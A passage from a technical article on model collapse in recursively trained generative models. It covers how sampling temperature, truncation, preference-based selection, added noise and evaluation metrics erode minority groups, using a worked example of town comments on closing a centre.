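Developers could also stop the sampler later in each successive generation. If t₀ shrinks towards zero, the distribution converges to the original for any positive share of fresh data, again assuming perfect learning. In a 50-generation calculation on a two-dimensional mixture, the error kept falling under schedules that shrank t₀ to zero but levelled off under those with a positive final t₀.

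Real networks also make learning errors. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analyses how these errors accumulate when they are small. An error made m generations ago contributes in proportion to (1 − α)^(2m), where α is the fraction of fresh data. With 10% fresh data, an error from ten generations back still contributes 12% of its original size, and with 50% it contributes about a millionth. If new errors never fall below some positive size, the model can't converge to the true distribution.

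In one experiment, a diffusion model was trained recursively on a ten-dimensional Gaussian mixture for 20 generations. With 10% fresh data the samples dispersed, with 50% they spread moderately but kept their structure, and with 90% they stayed stable. The dispersal is the opposite of thinning, but the plots show only two of the ten dimensions, and samples can spread out without any component losing weight.

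The kind of smoothing varies across image experiments. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* reports that images lost fine detail over eight generations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It attributes this to errors in the learned sampler, because early stopping alone would have added fine-grained noise. Drift also varies by learner. In a benchmark of ten learners by Zhang and colleagues, single-generation measurements failed to predict the drift of one standard diffusion sampler.

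Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) found local concentration instead in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*. They retrained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 under the replace regime, starting with up to 32,768 real images. The generated images gathered into many compact clusters, while their overall range stayed fairly stable. The average distance from a generated image to its nearest training image fell almost exponentially, and after several generations the models mostly copied their training data. With only 1,024 starting images, the model was already copying its training data in the first generation.

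Variance would not reflect much of this loss, because many tight clusters can cover as wide a range as the original images. Shi and colleagues found that the entropy of the training set tracked the change far better, with a correlation of 0.91 between entropy and the logarithm of the distance to the nearest training image. Copying may also explain why the clusters form. A model that only copies behaves like a kernel estimate with zero bandwidth, so each training image becomes an item with a count of 1. After ten generations of such copying, only about 16% of the images would have any copies left.

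## Sampling and filtering: temperature, truncation and selection

Most of the losses described so far come from sampling error, and a large enough sample would nearly eliminate them. But developers usually sample with settings that favour probable output, and they often discard some of the output before the next fit. Either step changes the distribution itself, so a larger sample does not help. To isolate this effect, the calculations below assume unlimited samples, exact fits and views that lie far apart. They use the replace regime except where retained data is mentioned.

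### Temperature

Sampling at temperature T means drawing from a density proportional to f(x)^β, where f is the model's density and β = 1/T. A temperature below 1 means β is above 1, which makes probable outputs even more probable.

A Gaussian component with weight p, mean μ and standard deviation σ contributes a density proportional to (p/σ) · exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²). Raising this to the power β gives

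(p/σ)^β · exp(−β(x − μ)²/2σ²).

The exponential now belongs to a Gaussian with variance σ²/β, and the area under it is proportional to σ. Multiplying that area by the constant in front gives the component's new weight, which is proportional to

p^β · σ^(1−β).

In a well-separated mixture only one component matters at any point, so the calculation applies to each component in turn.

Suppose 95% of comments support closing the town centre and 5% oppose it, and the comments within each view have variance 1. Suppose also that every generation samples at a temperature of 0.8, so β = 1.25.

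| Generation | Weight of the small view | Variance within each view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.33 |

The variance falls by 20% each generation, but the small view's decline speeds up. When the views have equal spreads, σ cancels out, and each generation raises the odds against the small view to the power 1.25. The odds start at 19 to 1, rise to about 40 to 1 and then 100 to 1, and reach about 8,000 to 1 by the fifth generation. In samples of 1,000 comments, the small view would have an expected count of about three by the third generation, and ordinary drift would soon eliminate it.

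With two equally varied views, the starting weights determine whether the smaller view loses half its weight or half its variance first. The variance has halved once the accumulated power reaches 2. At that point, a view that started at weight p has weight p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is less than half of p if p was below 29%. A view that starts below 29% therefore loses half its weight before it loses half its variance, whatever the temperature. If the two views start with equal weight, their weights stay the same and only their variance shrinks.

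When spreads differ, repeated sampling at low temperature favours the component with the highest peak, p/σ, so a minority view with a small enough spread can take over. A temperature above 1 has the opposite effects. With β = 0.8, the 5% view grows to 8.7% in one generation and keeps growing towards one half, while both views widen. A high temperature therefore prevents disappearance but distorts the town's opinions in another direction.

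Fresh data help less against the effect of temperature than against drift. If 10% of each training set consists of new comments from residents, the small view settles at a weight of about 0.65%, of which 0.5 points come directly from the new comments. Because most of its comments are then fresh, the small view keeps more than 90% of its variance, while the larger view keeps only about 35%. Without the temperature setting, the small view's long-run average weight would have stayed at 5%.

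### Temperature applied step by step

Language models write one token at a time, and the temperature setting changes each choice of token separately, so they don't sample from f(x)^β. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that token temperature can have the opposite effect to temperature applied to whole sequences. In its example, the first choice leads either to a single continuation or to 100 equally likely ones. A higher token temperature moves that choice towards an even split, and the chance that two outputs are identical approaches 25%. If 90% of outputs originally took the varied branch, this chance would have started at about 2%, so the higher temperature would have reduced variety.

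For a small view, the difference between applying temperature to whole sequences and applying it token by token depends on how many phrasings each side has. Suppose the first word of a comment settles its position. Supporters then choose among 16 equally likely phrasings, while opponents all use one slogan. Applying a temperature of 0.8 to whole sequences lowers the opponents' share only from 5% to 4.8%, because their slogan is nearly as probable as any single supporting comment. Applying it token by token lowers their share to 2.5%, because the number of phrasings that follow doesn't affect the first choice. The derivation for Gaussians therefore indicates the direction of the effect in text, but not its size.

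A developer also cannot recover what a model has lost simply by raising the temperature afterwards. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that temperature does not distinguish between valid and invalid continuations, so any rare view it brings back comes with more errors.

Diffusion models have their own versions of temperature. *Temporal Score Rescaling for Temperature Sampling in Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) compares two of them on handwritten digits, using data in which each digit is roughly equally common. One reduces the random noise that the sampler adds at each step, and its output was 40.4% ones and 28.7% nines. The other rescales the direction in which the model moves each sample. It gave clearer images and kept the digit shares close to those of ordinary sampling.

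The formula for weights might explain the surplus of ones, since a digit written with a single stroke probably varies less than the others and so has a higher peak. It doesn't obviously explain the nines. The paper suggests that straight and curved strokes, which many digits share, are easier to generate with less noise. The comparison, which covers a single round of sampling, shows that a developer can sharpen output without losing whole categories.

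### Truncation

Some samplers remove improbable output altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable next tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. Xie and Hu warn that strict settings for either method remove rare events from the next model's training text.

The simplest case to analyse is a filter that discards every sample whose density under the mixture falls below a threshold. Density is highest at the centre of a view, so once the threshold rises above a small view's peak, the filter deletes the whole view. For two views with equal spreads and weights p₁ and p₂, the same threshold cuts the larger view at

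z = √(2 ln(p₁/p₂))

standard deviations from its mean. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05 this is 2.43. The filter trims 1.5% of the supporters' comments, which costs them about 10% of their variance, and deletes every opposing comment. For a view with a weight of 1%, the cut falls at 3.03 standard deviations, where it affects only 0.2% of the larger view. An analyst who inspected the supporters' comments would hardly notice such a filter.

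A slightly gentler cut only delays the result. If the researcher discards the least probable 5% of comments, 27% of the opposing comments survive the first round, all of them close to the view's centre. The view then has a weight of 1.4% and about 4% of its original variance. The next round discards another 5%, and the threshold now lies above the small view's peak, so none of its comments survive.

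Token-level truncation can be just as abrupt. If a comment's first word determines its position and top-p sampling uses a threshold of 0.95, the supporters' first word reaches the threshold alone and the model never writes an opposing comment. With a threshold of 0.96, both words stay and the shares don't change. If comments on both sides open in the same way and diverge gradually, the filter may never be able to eliminate a position by removing a single token.

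### Selection by preference

Lowering the temperature or truncating the distribution makes improbable output rarer. Selection by people depends instead on which output they like best. Users of the image generator Midjourney, for example, receive four pictures for each request and pick one to enlarge, and the data set JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models a loop in which the current model draws K samples and a user picks one of them. The probability of picking sample x is proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) measures how much people like x. The next model trains on the picks. When K is very large, each round multiplies the density at x by e^r(x) and rescales the total to 1. For finite K, no item's density can grow by more than a factor of K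 in one round.

They proved that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, until only the items with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions to one another. The loss therefore depends on what people prefer. If readers prefer one position but are indifferent to how people argue for it, the rival position disappears and the preferred one doesn't thin at all. If they also prefer one phrasing, the preferred position loses its other phrasings too.

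Suppose readers see two comments at a time and pick a supporting comment over an opposing one 60% of the time. A small opposing view then shrinks by about 20% per generation, from 5% of comments to 0.6% after ten generations. Unlike temperature, this selection would also shrink a majority view that readers disliked, though more slowly at first, and would expand a small view that they preferred.

Ferbach and colleagues trained a diffusion model on eight Gaussian clusters, and it ended up producing only one when the reward favoured points near that cluster's centre. They gave every point within a fixed radius the same reward to keep the remaining cluster from shrinking to a single point. They also trained an image model on CIFAR-10 for ten rounds, keeping 2,500 of every 50,000 generated pictures. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed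 to aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in its predicted class, the class shares still grew steadily more uneven, although this reward did not favour any particular class by design. A filter for apparent quality can therefore remove small categories unintentionally.

Mixing in real data kept the class shares roughly even in the second experiment, but two thirds of each training set was real. Ferbach and colleagues considered training sets with λ synthetic items per real one. They proved that if λ is below 1/(K − 1), the relative entropy between the model and the real data never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). With K = 4 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 0.36 nats. Deleting a 5% view while leaving everything else in proportion gives a relative entropy of only 0.05 nats, so the theorem can't guarantee that the view survives. The real items give a better guarantee, because they make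 up 1/(1 + λ) of every training set and contain the view at its original weight.

The effect of selection also depends on who curates the data and why. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines people who deliberately submit misleading choices, and finds that adding a limited amount of real data doesn't stop them from steering the model. People's preferences may also change as they see more model output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models this feedback and lists diversity collapse among its risks, but finds that a developer can steer where the process settles by choosing which real data to mix in and how much.

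### Selection against a narrow reference

A filter can remove variety even if nobody prefers one view. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied organisations such as hospitals and banks, which can't share their records and so may each check synthetic data against their own. Each organisation's records cover only part of the population, so a good example of something missing from them looks like an error.

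In their model, the filter scores samples by closeness to a target and keeps the closest share α. Suppose the target is the typical supporting comment. If the researcher keeps the closest 95%, she discards the 5% of comments that oppose closure and leaves the supporters' variety almost intact. From the next generation on, the filter can cut only supporting comments, so the supporters' variety begins to thin. If she keeps the closest 25%, the opponents disappear and the supporters lose 96% of their variance in the same generation.

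Qiao and colleagues proved that for a single Gaussian this selection drives the mean to the target and the variance to zero, even in the accumulate regime, which otherwise prevents collapse. Sampling error alone reduces the variance only to a limited extent in that regime, because its cut at fit i shrinks as 1/i². Selection also acts only on the newest batch, about 1/i of the pool, but its cut is about ψ/i, where ψ measures how strongly the filter contracts a batch. These cuts add up without limit, so the variance after t generations is roughly proportional to t^(−ψ). This power law is their second theorem, and it holds under the assumption that the chain stays near the target.

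For a one-dimensional view whose centre is already at the target, ψ is the share of variance that the filter removes from a batch. It is 0.24 if the filter keeps 95% of samples and 0.97 if it keeps 25%. The table follows from these values.

| Share of samples kept | Variance after 1 generation, replace | Variance after 10 generations, accumulate | Variance after 100 generations, accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
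| 95% | 76% | 60% | 36% |
| 50% | 14% | 14% | 2% |
| 25% | 3% | 10% | 1% |

An accumulating pool keeps the original comments that express a view, even if the filter rejects every new one. But the view's share of the pool after t generations is then its original share divided by t + 1. A 5% view falls to 0.45% after ten generations and 0.05% after 100.

In ten-dimensional simulations, Qiao and colleagues kept the top 5% of samples in each of 300 generations. Chains with selection followed almost the same path whether they used 100 or 500 samples per generation, while chains with plain replacement collapsed much more slowly with 500. This is good evidence that selection causes loss separately from drift, rather than just speeding it up.

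They also tested a mixture with unequal weights, and measured its total dispersion and the weight of its smallest component after 200 generations.

| Regime | Dispersion left (100 / 300 / 500 samples) | Smallest component's weight (100 / 300 / 500 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulate | 97% / 103% / 100% | 28% / 21% / 24% |
| Accumulate with selection | 7% / 14% / 7% | 16% / 17% / 16% |
| Replace | 8% / 64% / 56% | 0% / 11% / 21% |
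| Replace with selection | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 1% |

Qiao and colleagues interpret these weights as erosion of the minority component. This is clearly right under replacement, although with only 100 samples the component vanished even without selection. But under accumulation, the smallest component still had at least 16% of the weight after most of the dispersion had gone. If the components began far apart, dispersion could fall this much only if their means had also moved closer together. The surviving weight may then belong to a component near the target instead of the original minority, in which case there was merging as well as thinning.

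The image experiments used ten organisations with very different mixtures of classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 200,000 pictures, a filter chose 50,000 for a growing pool, and the next model trained on 50,000 pictures from that pool. The first model trained on real pictures, which afterwards served only as references for the filter. One measure of variety was recall, the share of real pictures that fall within the range of the generated ones.

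On CIFAR-10, random selection gave a recall of 0.48, while choosing the pictures closest to the average of a skewed reference gave 0.35. The same filter did slightly better than random selection on STL-10, another collection of everyday objects (0.58 against 0.53), and much better on faces (0.46 against 0.28), so a skewed reference doesn't always reduce variety. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike in structure that even a biased reference retains their basic features. Recall, like other overall scores, can't distinguish thinning from disappearance. A more direct test used only aeroplanes as the reference, and the class shares quickly became less even.

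Their remedy lets the organisations build stand-ins for their combined data without exchanging records. In the more effective version, every organisation scores each synthetic picture, and a picture counts for less the better covered the organisation it serves already is. Recall rose to 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and to 0.71 on both STL-10 and faces. The filter should protect a view that dominates one organisation's records, but it would help less with a minority view spread thinly across all of them.

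They ran a similar test with text, fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama-2-7B on news summaries. The filter kept the generated summaries that shared the most wording with real ones about technology. Performance on other topics fell below that of random selection early on and stayed there, but the test doesn't show which kind of loss caused this.

### Down-weighting the most probable output

If favouring probable output causes both losses, ignoring some of that output during training might prevent them. *ForTIFAI* does this for language models with a training objective called truncated cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy penalises a model more for tokens to which it gave a lower probability. The truncated version ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9.

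The argument for it starts with one Gaussian. Discarding everything within a standard deviations of the mean multiplies the variance by

1 + aφ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ its cumulative probability. If biased sampling multiplies the variance by some λ below 1 in each generation, the right choice of a cancels the loss. The margin for error is small. In a simulation with 10,000 samples per generation, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the collapse considerably, but at 0.80 the variance could grow without limit.

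A filter that keeps the less typical comments on either side of a view's centre may not save a small view. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 and a temperature of 0.8, the researcher could also discard the densest 20% of comments before each refit, as *ForTIFAI* does for Gaussian mixtures. All the discarded comments come from the centre of the supporters' larger view. Removing them widens that view enough to offset the narrowing from temperature, and after five generations the supporters' variance is within about 1% of its starting value. The opponents' weight still falls from 5% to 0.1%, compared with 0.01% without the filter. Their variance falls to 0.33, because the filter removes none of their comments.

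The filter fails because it raises a small view's weight by the same factor of 1.25 each generation, while temperature cuts that weight by a larger factor as the view shrinks. Holding the opponents at 5% would require discarding about half of all comments, which would increase the supporters' variance by roughly 50% per generation. Without temperature, the 20% filter raises both the opponents' share and the supporters' variance too far. After five generations, the share has reached 15% and the variance has more than tripled.

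Truncated cross-entropy acts on tokens, so it can help small views more directly. Suppose the first word of a comment shows which side it takes, and 95% of comments begin with the supporters' word. While the model gives that word a probability above 0.9, the loss excludes it, so the model trains only on the opponents' word, whose probability rises. Once the supporters' word drops below 0.9, both words count again and its probability goes back up. An ideal model would therefore settle with the opponents at about 10%, whether their true share was 5% or 0.1%. The objective preserves a view that depends on one predictable choice, but at a share set by the threshold. It would raise the share of a recurring error in the same way, and it can't restore a view that is missing from the training text.

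The text experiments don't test this. *ForTIFAI* retrained two small language models, from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, over six stages, adding new human text each time, and tested which of two statements about the original text each model assigned a higher probability. It defined failure as accuracy below 75% on the oldest material. The new objective lengthened the time to failure by a factor of 2.3 according to the abstract and 1.7 according to the conclusion. The Llama model's accuracies on Wikipedia text agree with the lower figure. On a mixed data set, the same model fell below 75% after one round of regeneration with either objective, to 74.6% with ordinary training and 73.4% with the new one. The word frequencies of the generated Wikipedia text stayed closer to the original under the new objective, but common words dominate that comparison, so it is weak evidence about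 positions that few people hold.

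## When a small group keeps its share but loses its typical members

Random noise widens a model's output, while low temperatures, truncation and most filters narrow it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) argues that noise prevents collapse by restoring variance in directions that synthetic data under-represent. But noise can also cause core erosion by pushing items from a large group into a small group's region while scattering the small group's typical members. Most of the direct evidence for this comes from the preprint by Zhang and colleagues on predicting rare-mode collapse.

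### A rare region and its core

Zhang and colleagues train each model on 128 examples, a fixed number of them fresh and the rest from the previous model. Before training, they add random noise to some or all of the synthetic examples. The examples have no group labels. They fit the first model to real data, then repeat this procedure for six generations.

In the simplest version, the examples are points in a plane. The common group is centred at (−1.5, 0) and the rare group at (1.5, 0.7). In the real data, a vertical line through zero separates them completely. The rare region A is everything to the right of that line. The core B is a circle of radius 0.8 around the rare group's centre, which by calculation contains about 60% of the group. Zhang and colleagues apply their cutoff for failure, half of the original share, to B after the sixth generation.

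In the main comparison, the rare group makes up 5% of the real data, and 40 of the 128 examples are fresh. Each generation therefore gets an average of two fresh points from the rare group, about one of which is in the core.

### How noise fills the region and empties the core

Noise changes a region's share by the number of points it moves in minus the number it moves out. Suppose a model still matches the real data perfectly and produces 100 points, 95 common and five rare. The researchers then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.9 to both coordinates of every point.

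These settings imply that, on average, about eight of the 95 common points cross the line into A, while only 0.4 of the five rare points cross the other way. The average number of points in A therefore rises from 5 to 12.5. The average number in the core falls from 3 to 1.9, and about a third of those are common points that happened to land there.

The count in A rises because A borders a much larger group, and even a small chance of crossing brings in many points. The core surrounds a peak, where points are denser than in the area around it, so noise carries more of them out than in and the core's count falls.

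The next model fits this altered sample, and more noise is then added to its output. If every model reproduced the shares in its training data exactly, A's share would rise from 5% to about 17% over six generations, despite the fresh data. Zhang and colleagues ran this setting with a diffusion model, and the core failed in 26% of chains. When they applied the same test to A, few chains failed in most of the settings with noise.

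### Bags among T-shirts

The image experiment used two classes from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. T-shirts were the common class, and bags made up 20% of the real data. Region A contained every picture that a fixed classifier labelled as a bag. Region B, the core, contained the pictures it labelled as bags with at least the median confidence for real bags, so it held about half of the bags, or 10% of all pictures.

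The generator compressed each picture into eight numbers and learned to produce new sets of eight. The researchers added noise to these numbers before turning them back into pictures. Each training set had 72 fresh pictures and 56 synthetic ones.

On average, noise raised the share of synthetic pictures labelled as bags from 21.8% to 24.0% in each round, a gain of 2.26 percentage points before rounding. It lowered the share in the core from 6.5% to 2.8%, a loss of 3.74 points. In a batch of 56 pictures, that means about one more bag and two fewer typical bags. In each round, 67% to 76% of the core pictures left the core.

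These flows caused the loss mentioned in the first section. After six rounds with noise, core coverage was 57.4% of its reference level, although the share labelled as bags stayed above 20%. Without noise, core coverage was 81.9%.

Noise accounts for a little over half of the total loss. The rest probably comes from the image model, because sampling error alone does not lower a share on average. The table supports this by comparing the observed failures with two forecasts, one of which assumes that each model copies the shares in its training set.

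| Noise | Fresh pictures per round | Core failures observed | Full forecast | Forecast from copying shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 42.2% | 35.0% | 21.7% |
| None | 72 | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| 0.75 | 72 | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| 0.75 | 112 | 7.8% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

The copying forecast is too low in every row. For the full forecast, Zhang and colleagues calculated how many fresh, clean synthetic, and noisy synthetic examples would fall in each region. They then measured how the learner responds to counts like these in separate single fits, and chained the responses over six rounds. They fixed the forecasts before running the test chains, which makes the agreement more convincing. With 72 fresh pictures, the 95% intervals for the failure rate were 6% to 13% without noise and 25% to 46% with it, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

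The erosion occurred even though fresh data made up 56% of each training set. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which keeping old data prevents complete collapse, including Malet and Turinici's *Feature selective model collapse in diffusion models* (2026), which compares total replacement with training on a fixed budget. But a group can lose much of its core even without complete collapse.

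The lost pictures may not have been typical bags in the ordinary sense. In the plane, the core surrounds the group's peak, but here the core is the half of the bags that the classifier most easily distinguishes from T-shirts. Blurrier pictures could also lower the classifier's confidence. Noise raised a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 12.3 to 20.5, so some of the measured erosion may be a general loss of image quality.

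The noise experiment also covers only one pair of classes, one share of bags and two noise levels. With 128 examples per generation, a few pictures can change the result, and nobody knows whether the same flows would matter in a corpus of millions. The researchers added the noise themselves and did not test text. There is no sign yet that the preprint has passed peer review, and the researchers plan to release the code and records only on publication.

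### Ten learners and two distances

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in the plane with ten learners: three diffusion samplers, two flow-matching models, a generative adversarial network, an autoregressive model, a normalising flow, a variational autoencoder and a kernel density estimator. For nine of them, the forecasts of core failure were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points.

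The exception, a standard deterministic diffusion sampler called DDIM, had an average error of 16.4 points. With this sampler, the core's share of everything in A fell by 18% between the third and fifth rounds, compared with 2% to 7% for the others. By the sixth round, 47% of its points on the rare side were outliers. Truncating the sampling process reduced the outliers to 12.5% and the forecast error to 4.9 points. Core erosion can therefore depend heavily on a sampler setting unrelated to the data.

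They also compared two ways of adding noise with the same average variance per point, 0.81. One adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.9 to every synthetic point, and the other adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 to a quarter of them.

Which policy moves more points across the dividing line depends on how far the points are from it. A point at distance d crosses with probability 1 − Φ(d/σ), where σ is the noise level and Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. At a distance of 1, noise on every point moves 13% across, and concentrated noise moves 7%. At a distance of 3, noise on every point moves only 0.04% across, because small steps almost never reach the line, while concentrated noise moves 1.2%. Zhang and colleagues proved that the order reverses at exactly one distance, which is 1.46 here.

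When the researchers moved the group centres from 1.5 to 3 units either side of the line, all ten learners showed this reversal after one round. The effect on core failure after six rounds was harder to measure. With the groups close together, noise on every point caused fewer core failures than concentrated noise (24 percentage points fewer for the main diffusion model). With the groups far apart, most learners failed in over 98% of chains under either policy, which left almost no room for a difference. Only the autoregressive model and the kernel density estimator clearly showed the reversal. Both had about 15 points more failures when every point received noise, with wide 95% intervals of 3 to 27 points and 4 to 25 points.

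In these results, the policy that moved more points across the line had fewer core failures. This is probably because some of the points that cross land in the core and replace members the group has lost, rather than only disguising the damage.

The results for an even rarer group support this. When the rare group made up only 0.625% of the real data, or less than one point in 128, the core failed in 2.5% of chains with noise on every point and 11% with concentrated noise, compared with 26% and 52% for the 5% group. A smaller group should be harder to preserve, but its failure threshold is also lower, at 0.19% of output. Even if a model had lost the group completely, noise on the model's 88 synthetic points would, by calculation, put nearly 0.5% of the next training set inside the core. Common points alone can therefore be enough to pass the core test, and the count for A is misleading for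 the same reason.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall are the usual measures for separating realism from variety. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, defined them for a real distribution P and a model's distribution Q. The model has precision α at recall β if both distributions contain a common part μ such that

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q.

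Here ν_P is the part of the real data that the model misses, and ν_Q is the part of its output that does not match the real data. Most models have many such pairs, which form a curve.

Suppose real pictures are 80% T-shirts, 10% typical bags and 10% other bags, and after several generations the shares are 78%, 6% and 16%. All three kinds still occur, so the highest possible recall is 100%. At the point on the curve where precision equals recall, both are 94%. These figures are high even though the share of typical bags has fallen by 40%.

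The loss does show at the other end of the curve. At full recall, μ must equal P, so the model's output has to contain a scaled-down copy of the real distribution. Because typical bags are scarce, that copy can make up only 60% of the output. Precision is therefore 60%, which equals the share of its core that the group has kept. Sajjadi and colleagues estimate the curve by sorting real and generated pictures into 20 clusters, so their estimate shows the loss only if typical and other bags fall into different clusters.

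Later measures mostly leave out the informative part of the curve because they concentrate on the extreme values of precision and recall, as Sykes, Simon and Rabin point out in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (2024). To measure recall under recursive training, *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) draws a ball around each generated sample, reaching to its k-th nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of real samples inside at least one ball.

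A related measure, Coverage, is the share of balls around real samples that contain at least one generated sample. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, explain that a few generated samples can cover a dense region because each one lies inside many balls. A group's core is usually dense. With k = 5 and equal numbers of real and generated pictures, losing 40% of the typical bags would lower Coverage in the core only from 97% to about 90%, and across all the pictures in the example from 96.9% to 96.3%.

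Salvy and colleagues count up to k generated samples in each ball instead of stopping at one. *CADMA* (2026) pairs each generated sample with at most one real sample, so one typical bag can't be matched to several real ones. It separately reports real samples that have generated neighbours but no match, and surplus generated samples. In a test that gradually moved samples from six of seven Gaussian clusters into the seventh, the *CADMA* measure had an average error of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.025 for Salvy and colleagues' measure and about 0.2 for both Coverage and the older recall.

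Both improvements would detect the missing bags better but, like other overall scores, they can't show which group has lost members. *CADMA* also uses balls that reach to the 70th neighbour by default. In a small data set, balls that large could pair typical bags with atypical ones.

Researchers also disagree about what recall should measure. In *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) discuss a model whose output covers all the real data but is spread so widely that little of it falls where the real data are densest. They accept either a high or a low recall score for such a model, because "covering" a distribution can mean reaching all of it or reproducing its densities. Noise can spread out a small group in the same way. In their tests, the older recall metric gave high scores in such cases, so it could rate a group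 as fully covered even if it had lost many of its typical members.

### Checking what a label counts

For the town's comments, a classifier that labels each comment as for or against closure serves as region A. To measure the core as well, the researcher could list the opponents' most common arguments before the first round of training and track how often each argument appears.

She would also need to check whether each comment makes those arguments or only mentions them. A supporter of closure might write that the shops will not lose trade, whatever the opponents claim. Because loss of trade is a central argument against closure, a search for it would count that comment as part of the opponents' core, just as the core test in the plane counted common points that noise had moved there.

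## What language-model experiments show about phrasings and positions

A text experiment is relevant to the town's comments if it measures how varied the comments on each side are or how many comments each side still has. Many experiments on recursive training instead measure only the variety of a model's whole output, which can stay the same while one side disappears.

The retraining experiments also differ from the theory in how each generation starts. They use small language models of three billion parameters or fewer, and most of them fine-tune, or continue training, a model that has already learned from a large body of human text. If every generation starts from the same pretrained model, that model can supply words and opinions missing from the last sample, much as a prior does. Losses may then be slower or less permanent than the counting model predicts, and the output may drift towards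 what the pretrained model is most likely to produce.

### Wording narrows more than meaning

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), Guo, Shang and colleagues tested recursive training on three writing tasks. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, on about 307,000 news summaries, 41,000 scientific abstracts or 273,000 stories. The first model in each chain trained on human text. Each of the next five started from the pretrained weights and trained only on its predecessor's output.

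They measured three kinds of variety. Lexical variety includes the percentage of three-word sequences that are distinct. Syntactic variety is the average distance between the grammatical structures of sentences. Semantic variety is the average distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Each cell below gives the scores for human text, the first model, and the sixth model, in that order.

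| Task | Distinct three-word sequences | Syntactic variety | Semantic variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 / 68.5 / 49.2 | 3.17 / 1.65 / 0.82 | 46.6 / 47.2 / 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 / 48.3 / 29.5 | 4.52 / 3.80 / 4.10 | 40.4 / 39.4 / 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 / 44.2 / 38.6 | 4.84 / 4.23 / 1.96 | 43.7 / 41.4 / 42.5 |

Wording became less varied in all three tasks, while semantic variety hardly changed in two of them. Guo and colleagues conclude that synthetic training data affect diversity of form more than diversity of content.

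That may be too reassuring about minority positions. Every model received the same varied prompts, so its summaries would differ in topic even if it wrote them all the same way. The semantic score also barely responds to small groups. Suppose pairs of comments score 40 on average when both come from the same side and 50 when they come from opposite sides. If 5% of comments come from the minority side, the overall score is just under 41, and it falls to 40 if the minority disappears. The score for stories changed by about that much between the first and second models.

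The sampling settings probably explain much of the lexical loss. For news, Guo and colleagues used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.1, so the model always wrote its most probable token if that token had a probability of at least 10%. For stories, they used a threshold of 0.9. Between the first model and the sixth, the share of distinct three-word sequences fell by 28% for news and 13% for stories. They describe the decline as fastest for stories, which is true of syntax but not of this measure.

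Sampling that favours probable output also makes common habits more common. Many of the human abstracts included a link to data or code, and after a few rounds the models added such links repeatedly.

Lexical and syntactic variety fell considerably faster when Guo and colleagues filtered out the 20% of generated stories that a classifier rated least grammatical. Mixing in new human stories, which by the stated quantities made up about a fifth of each training set, helped only slightly. This fits the earlier calculation, in which fresh data did less to counter biased sampling than to counter drift.

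These measurements cover whole outputs, and the texts are not labelled by position, so the loss of wording could have happened within every kind of story or because some kinds disappeared. The nearly constant semantic score makes a wholesale loss of topics unlikely, however.

### Entropy and style

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output. The study tracked the model's uncertainty rather than its output by measuring the entropy of its predictions on a fixed set of examples. Over ten generations, the entropy fell from 3.48 to 0.78. If these figures are in nats, the effective number of choices for each token fell from about 32 to about two.

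Perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, gave no early warning. It improved from 30.9 to 23.0 over the first two generations and was only 25.2 at the third, when entropy had fallen by 39%. Perplexity reached 208 by generation 10. In five further runs on simple children's stories, entropy halved at generation 4 in the median run, and perplexity passed five times its lowest value at generation 6.

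The length of this warning depends on the thresholds. In the GPT-2 run, entropy had fallen below half its starting value by generation 4, but by then perplexity had more than doubled from its minimum. An analyst who used a doubling of perplexity as the threshold would have noticed both changes in the same generation.

As with the town's comments, entropy can fall because the model's outputs all take one side of a question, or because they argue for each side in only one way. A fall in entropy alone doesn't show which of these losses has occurred.

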